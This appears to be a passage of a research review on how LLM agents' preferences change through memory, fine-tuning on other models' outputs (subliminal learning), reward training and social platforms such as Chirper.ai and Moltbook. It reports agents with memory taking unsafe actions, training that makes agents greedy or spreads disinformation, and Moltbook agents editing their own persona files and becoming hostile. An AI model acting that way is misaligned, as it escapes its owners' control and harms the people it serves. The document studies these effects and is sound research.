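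Waiting longer before retesting is useful with people but not with agents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after they had talked to a persuader. The effect of AI persuaders on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. People forget and have other experiences in the meantime. An agent with the same weights and context has the same probabilities of giving each answer after ten months as after ten seconds, so the equivalent of a delay is new text, new sessions or updates to its memory. New text alone can undo a change, and may have done so for the Claude agents that moved toward extremists and then mostly moved back.

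### Notes that enter memory

A memory note can outlast the context it came from, but it rarely preserves that context exactly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can change the recorded strength of a preference, because each summary loses some detail. "Prefers the footbridge if the roof can wait a year" might become "prefers the footbridge" and then "strongly supports the footbridge", even if nobody mentions the footbridge again. A no-interaction control therefore needs as many memory updates as the discussion group, or this distortion will look like an effect of the discussion.

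Summaries can still carry a good deal of influence. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested this by replacing the model and keeping the history. The table shows the paper's scores for Qwen3.5-27B on two tasks when it continued from its own history or from that of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B.

| History that the stronger model received | Web shopping | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 62.1 | 51.8 |
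| The weaker model's, in full | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| The weaker model's, as a summary | 37.0 | 37.9 |

On shopping, the summary still caused a drop three quarters as large as the full history did. The stronger model may have copied the weaker one's habits, but it may also have lacked information it would have collected itself. These scores also measure competence, so they show that a summary can change later behavior, but not that it can change a preference.

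*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares agents that could consult stored records of past successes and failures with the same models without that memory. The agents with memory sometimes took unsafe actions in new tasks, while the models without it never did. The memory must have contributed, but the researchers wrote some of the records, and the experiment didn't test whether the agents' preferences among outcomes had changed. An agent might simply repeat whatever actions are associated with success in its records.

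*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a memory swap within a social group. Fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B had fixed personas, wrote their own memories and chose whom to contact on three simulated social platforms. In one simulated world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave copies of ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memory or persona, and had the copies take a set of personality tests outside that world.

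On average over 20 pairs, giving an ordinary agent either the authoritarian agent's memory or its persona moved the ordinary agent's results about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. The two effects add up to about 120%, so they must overlap, probably because the authoritarian agent wrote the memory in its own persona. The memory carries that persona's voice and judgments along with a record of what happened, so swapping it doesn't isolate how much of the shift comes from encounters with other agents.

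Data from the same study would allow a cleaner test. Alisch and colleagues ran their world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point, so each persona has ten memories, each of a different history. A researcher could give an agent the memory that the same persona wrote in another run. Any difference in its answers would then come from what happened to the persona in that run, including what other agents said.

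Alisch and colleagues also restarted agents in the running world with another agent's memory and conversation history. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memory and history took no actions over the next 24 hours. The authoritarian agent had itself fallen silent by then, so the ordinary agent behaved like its donor despite its own persona. But because the test swapped memory and history together, we can't tell which of them mattered. Silence is also easy to continue, since a model whose history shows it repeatedly ending its turn will probably do so again. All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, and a less extreme donor might have had much less effect.

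### Preferences learned from unrelated outputs

Once training has changed the weights, a preference can last without any record of where it came from. It can even come from text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated their experiment as follows:

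1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued thousands of sequences of numbers, and a filter removed everything that wasn't a correctly formatted sequence.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. They asked the student to name its favorite animal.

A control student trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction. In many cases, students named the teacher's animal more often than the controls did, and the effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

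The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that preferred those animals. In the animal experiments, about half of the Qwen students' answers no longer clearly named a single animal, so the training had disrupted more than a preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a moderate effect in models that also process images, with one target animal making up 40.4% of choices, compared with 30.5% in the control.

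The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs for the number prompts then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

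$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student's weights can't move against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer, because $\Delta$ contains many changes and the step may reproduce only some of them. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for other reasons as well, and the guarantee disappears.

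Transfer can still occur without it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number sequences. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
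|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when students learn from numbers. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include some for animal names, and removing the ones for animal names sharply reduced the transfer.

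Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights without changing the original weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA, though it may in other models.

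Nief and colleagues also found that the effect of a change in the weights can depend on the context. They trained a Qwen student with the model's usual opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen, a helpful assistant. With that instruction, one version of the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favorite animal. Without it, the student mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for the model before training. A researcher who questions a trained model in an empty context could therefore miss a lasting change. Researchers should ask the questions under several instructions, including the one used in training.

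Learning from a teacher's outputs is a form of influence, because the student would have ended up with different preferences if the teacher had had different ones. In a conversation, though, the budget agent reads a claim about the footbridge and can dispute it or ask for evidence, and the claim stops mattering once it is gone from the context and memory. A student model trained on a teacher's numbers gets no claim about wolves to dispute. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones matched only for frequency, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Training adjusts the student's weights to make such numbers more likely. As a side effect, the student picks up the preference, which can then affect any later conversation.

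### Training through interaction

Interactions can change an agent's weights when developers train the agent on the results. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model play games against each other and adjusted the weights to increase each player's own points. In one game, two players exchange messages and then divide some coins, which are usually worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and each lets the other have all the coins when the other values them more.

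Models from several families became greedy in all three games tested. In the coin game, they told the truth about how much the coins were worth to them but still asked for all of them. Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained this way earned 27.5 points per round when playing each other, while agents rewarded for their combined points earned 49.9. The agents interacted in both cases, so the reward, not the interaction itself, determined whether they became greedy.

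A third method, Advantage Alignment, trains agents to pursue their own points while accounting for how their choices affect their partners. Its agents earned 41.6 points with each other and punished greedy partners, although two of eight training runs produced greedy agents. As in the donor game, cooperation doesn't prove concern for others. Piche and colleagues measured how agents played, not what they said they valued, so the greedy agents too may have learned only a strategy for these games. Researchers could help distinguish a new strategy from a new preference by offering each agent the choice from the stag hunt example, between 3 points for itself and 2.5 for each player, before and after training.

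In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of these messages, and the models were then trained on the winners. After training, harmful content was more common in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. With one training method, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% before training to 4.8% after, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. A control trained on randomly chosen messages would separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of training on the model's own text.

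Training can also make agents more inclined to agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gives agents no reward when a negotiation fails. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the share of debates in which all three agents ended with the same answer rose from 13.4% to 43.4% after training that favored the consensus. Part of the increase came from better formatting, since unreadable answers fell from 11% to 0.6%. If those failures were independent, fixing them alone would have raised full agreement only to about 19%. The rest of the increase is a lasting change in how the agents debate, but what they would choose on their own may not have changed.

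*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) connects such training to the formal models of opinion. Three copies of a small Qwen model each learn to favor a different quality in written answers, and each is also pulled toward the group. In every round, agent $v$ adjusts its probabilities $q$ for two candidate answers to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r_v] - \beta_v\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\bar q_v).$$

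Here $r_v$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar q_v$ combines the probabilities of the agents that influence it, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ departs from $\bar q_v$, and $\beta_v$ sets how strongly the agent is pulled toward $\bar q_v$. If the group is evenly split between two answers and the agent gets 1 more reward for the first, the agent's best probability for that answer is about 62% when $\beta_v = 2$ and about 88% when $\beta_v = 0.5$.

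This training adjusts only how likely one answer is relative to the other, and in the experiment both answers became less likely. So a model can come to clearly prefer one answer to the other while becoming less likely to write either. A forced choice between the library and the footbridge would detect such a change, but the trained agent might propose something else if the town asked it an open question about what to do with the money.

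## Observation of agent populations over many conversations

Most experiments so far have lasted no more than a few dozen messages, and the researchers decided who talked to whom and about what. Agents on a public platform can post for months, come across thousands of others and choose whom to answer. Observing them can reveal changes that are too slow or rare to appear in an experiment. But observers usually have no matched group of agents that didn't interact, and they rarely know what an agent preferred when it arrived.

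### A long simulation with known starting values

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports a simulation that falls between an experiment and field observation. It used 1,238 agent personas created from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). The agents talked in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, and each took part in about six conversations. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the agent's memory, including an estimate of how the conversation had affected its values.

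A separate model then judged each agent's values from what it had said. The table uses the stricter of two scoring rules. Its last column gives the share of agents that ended up both traditional and survival-oriented. The researchers had assigned that combination to only 10.3% of agents.

| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted after that | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end |
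|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

Few agents drifted, but the population's final mix of values was very different from the one the researchers had assigned. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Most of the difference was apparently there by the end of the second conversation, because over half the agents never expressed their assigned values. Someone who compared only the assigned and final values would probably miss this and conclude that the conversations had changed the agents.

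Other details in the personas seem to have contributed to the problem. When Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country and religion in a smaller test with 82 agents, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose to 71%. Agents instructed to be persuasive were also more likely to fail, perhaps because they chose arguments that sounded convincing over ones that fitted their values.

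The drift figures may be too low, though. The researchers compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two conversations. For an average agent, they make up about a third of it. The agents were also already talking to someone in those conversations, so any influence that acted quickly would count as a failure to express the assigned values. A private questionnaire before the first conversation would distinguish early influence from that failure.

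### A year on Chirper.ai

On Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2023, people write a short backstory for an agent and watch it post, reply and follow others. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 of these agents over about a year. They converted the posts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

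Over time, agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less, while agents became more similar to those they followed. This similarity grew about sixfold in a year, and it also grew among 4,805 agents with no backstory. Hashemi and Macy interpret this as evidence of social influence, though they call their study descriptive, not causal.

Agents that were already alike were more likely to follow each other. This can't by itself explain why their similarity kept growing, but a change of model could. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, about three months into the data. If the new models wrote in a more uniform style, all agents would have become more alike, even if they had never read each other's posts. Comparing connected pairs with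 unconnected pairs over the same months would help rule this out.

Agents could also have moved away from their original backstories because the platform rewrote their instructions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes how Chirper's software gradually refined an account's description of itself.

The political findings are even less informative about drift. Hashemi and Macy used GPT-4o mini to label posts that contained political terms, and found 7,185 agents that leaned liberal and 943 that leaned conservative. They averaged each agent's posts over the whole period, so an agent that moved from conservative to liberal would look like a moderate. The imbalance could come from the models, the people who wrote the backstories or the other agents.

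Adding the posts and leanings of an agent's neighbors to its backstory improved predictions of its politics, raising the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) from 64 to 69. But neighbors would help predict an agent's politics even if they had no influence on it, because agents tend to follow others like themselves.

### Separating influence from the choice of company

Fadaei and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with data from the same platform. They measured gendered language rather than preferences. For each agent, GPT-4o mini scored the language of all of a week's posts on a scale from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). The scores depend partly on topics such as sports, so they reflect more than style. The main sample had about 20,000 agents and 1.6 million posts.

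To measure choice, they looked at which agents started following each other. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The effect then disappeared, reversed slightly in weeks 17 to 32 and later returned. To measure influence, they modeled how much each agent's score changed from one week to the next:

$$\Delta X_{it} = \varphi X_{i,t-1} + \gamma \bar{X}_{N(i),t-1} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

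$X_{i,t-1}$ is agent $i$'s score in the previous week, and $\bar{X}_{N(i),t-1}$ is the average score of the agents it followed. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between agents, $\tau_t$ for anything that affected all of them equally in week $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for the remaining variation. If agents move toward those they follow, $\gamma$ is positive.

For most of the year, there was no clear evidence of influence. In weeks 33 to 48, $\gamma$ was positive but small, at 0.02 and then 0.05 standard deviations. Because two agents can influence each other at the same time, the researchers also used a second method based on agents two steps away in the network, whose posts should affect an agent only through the accounts it follows. This method gave larger estimates of 0.07 and 0.25.

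The second method fails if a topic spreads through one part of the network by another route, such as a list of trending posts. Agents two steps apart could then change together without any influence through the accounts between them. The term $\tau_t$ doesn't correct for this, because it removes only what affects the whole platform. The evidence for influence is therefore suggestive, and the size of the influence is uncertain.

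Individual agents' scores moved up and down a lot, but the average stayed near the middle of the scale all year. In the simulation by Atif and colleagues, most individuals were stable, but the population's values were distorted. A survey of the whole population therefore can't show whether its members have changed, nor can tracking individuals show whether they started with the intended values.

### The same agents on Moltbook

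Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule to read and post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how their owners can write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) split each agent's posts into an early half and a late half and compared their average embeddings. Most agents changed only modestly. The agents didn't move in a shared direction, and they were about as likely to move away from the platform's average as toward it.

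The researchers also looked for influence from particular posts. When an agent commented on a post, they compared the 20 posts it wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterward. If the post had influenced the agent, the later posts should resemble it more than the earlier ones did. On average they didn't, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Upvotes also had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next.

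This is fairly good evidence that commenting on a post didn't change what agents wrote about. It's weaker evidence about preferences, because embeddings mostly capture the subject of a text. If the budget agent had argued for repairing the library roof in January and against it in February, its measured drift could still have been small, because its posts in both months would have been about the roof.

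Contact on Moltbook was also shallow. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment got a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The lack of influence may be due to this shallow contact, so it may not predict the effect of several rounds of argument.

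Over a longer period, agents' writing did become less varied. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed Moltbook from January to June and measured the average distance between two texts the same agent wrote in the same week. On this scale, 0 means identical texts and about 0.89 is typical of unrelated posts by different Reddit users. Moltbook agents averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. The agents' figure fell by about 0.013 per week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no such decline.

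To check whether a change to the platform was responsible, Lai and colleagues compared agents of different ages in the same calendar week, since a new model or a big news story could affect old and new agents alike. The older agents still wrote less varied texts. The agents' writing also became less like human writing on Reddit over the months, but here agents of different ages didn't differ within a week. The loss of variety therefore seems to come with an agent's age, and the growing difference from human writing with the date.

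These results are consistent with the earlier finding of little drift, because an agent can keep the same average subject while its posts cluster more tightly around it. The narrowing may not come from other agents, since an agent's posts could also narrow if it keeps reading its own notes and old posts. The study had no agents that posted for weeks without reading anyone else, so we can't tell from it which cause was responsible.

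### Who is steering the agents?

An agent can also change because its owner adjusts it. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents, and 50 had adjusted their agent's setup. About two thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner had told his agent to focus on whether people could afford food, then broadened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. To an observer, the agent would seem to have developed a new interest.

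Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human steering from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it at odd moments should make the intervals irregular. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second.

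A simple calculation shows why this test can go wrong. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and each time posts with probability $p$, with no human involved. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

$$\sqrt{1-p}.$$

This is below 0.5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half of its checks scores about 0.71, so the test wouldn't classify it as autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the platform's instructions changed on February 5 from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for six days before and six days after the switch would score about 1.24, and the test would classify it as influenced by a person even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

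Irregular timing is also common among accounts that are plainly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active accounts and found that 99 posted at irregular intervals, although their typical interval was under four minutes. One produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of about a hundredth of a second.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, which should have affected accounts steered by people differently from autonomous ones. But the paper reports in one passage that the accounts steered by people came back first, and in another that the autonomous ones did.

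Li also traced six themes that drew worldwide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None of the first posters counted as autonomous under the test, though two couldn't be classified from their timing. This is weak evidence that people started the themes, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

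Even a perfect timing test would miss most human influence, because an agent can post on a regular schedule while following beliefs its owner wrote. Accounts may also resemble each other only because they have the same owner. Li cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time.

The platform also influenced how agents behaved. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and followed it. Around March 1, a new version included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and posts per day fell by 48%. New limits on agents' first-day activity, introduced on February 8, cut the average from 33 actions to four. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's files from an internet archive. Without those versions, a researcher could have mistaken either drop for a loss of interest in socializing.

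### Writing for a human audience

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that Moltbook's front page has the slogan "Humans welcome to observe". Agents that expect human readers might write more dramatically, much as an agent that suspects a test might try to please the researcher. But an agent that connects through software may never see the front page, so the slogan doesn't show that agents expect human readers.

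Before the shutdown, 17.2% of content used the phrase "my human" or similar language, but the platform's instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, which may explain some of these posts. To measure the effect of an audience, the platform could tell a random half of its agents that only other agents will read a post, and the rest that people will read it too. If claims of consciousness were more common in the second group, at least some of them would be a response to the human audience.

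### Conversations between copies of Claude

People and platforms have less opportunity to steer a conversation between two copies of the same model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, describes open-ended conversations of this kind. Nearly all turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. Many then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tended to reach from different starting points.

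The model doesn't necessarily prefer these subjects, because a conversation can end up somewhere that neither participant would have chosen. A habit of answering warmth with slightly more warmth would be enough to cause this, since two copies of the model share the habit and neither holds the other back. If each message is 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth is about four times as effusive as the first. Similarly, in the naming game, the agents' first choices didn't indicate which letter a population would settle on.

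If the model prefers the subject its copies converge on, it should choose that subject over other attractive ones at the start of a conversation and return to it after an interruption. If a conversational habit causes the convergence, a partner that answers plainly should stop the escalation. The convergence would count as preference drift only if the copies' answers to separate questions about their preferences changed during the conversation. Having one copy write alone for the same number of turns would show whether the convergence requires a partner.

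### Shared news and missing agents

Two connected agents can change together because they've read the same news. Suppose a storm damages the town's only bridge, and two agents that follow each other both start to favor the footbridge. Their views have converged without either agent persuading the other. Connected agents are especially likely to read the same things, so a researcher needs to compare them with agents that read about the storm but not each other's posts.

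A population's preferences can also seem to change because some of its members leave. Suppose 50 agents would give the library 70% of the money and 50 would give it 50%, and none of them changes its mind. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second stop posting, the average among the remaining agents falls from 60% to 55%.

This is a serious problem on Moltbook. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the 40-day period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. Following only the agents that stayed active throughout avoids the error in the example, but it leaves out agents that may have stopped because they changed, or because their owners disliked how they had changed.

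### Records that would allow causal conclusions

Each of these explanations calls for records that researchers rarely have.

| Other explanation | Records needed | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents choose each other | Preferences before each follow, and its date | Equally similar pairs that never connected |
| Shared news | Everything each agent read, including outside the platform | Agents that read the same news but not each other |
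| Instructions from owners or the platform | Every version of the instructions, and who changed them | Periods with no edits |
| Model updates | The exact model behind each message | Agents that changed model and agents that didn't, in the same week |
| Agents leaving | Last measured preferences and the reason for leaving | Agents that left and agents that stayed, before the departures |

The record of who changed an agent's instructions matters because the agent may have changed them itself. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that Moltbook agents can edit their own persona files if they have permission, and mentions cases in which agents' personalities drifted and they became hostile. If an agent rewrites its persona after a discussion, the edit may be how the discussion has a lasting effect, whereas the same edit by its owner is an outside cause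 of drift.

Even thorough records can omit causes that nobody thought to record. The platform could address this by randomly choosing which posts each agent sees. If agents shown arguments for the footbridge later favored it more than agents shown other posts, the arguments would be the likely cause. The platform would have to randomize by community rather than by agent, since agents that saw the arguments could repeat them to agents that didn't. Researchers would also need to ask about preferences in private calls, because public posts could reflect compliance.

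Software agents allow one more test that's impossible with people. If the platform has saved an agent's full context and memory, and the same model is still available, researchers can replace one post in the context with a neutral one and ask the agent the same question again. Repeating this many times would show how much that post affects the answer. The test would miss indirect effects, such as the agent following someone new because of the post, unless the researchers also reran everything the agent did after reading it.
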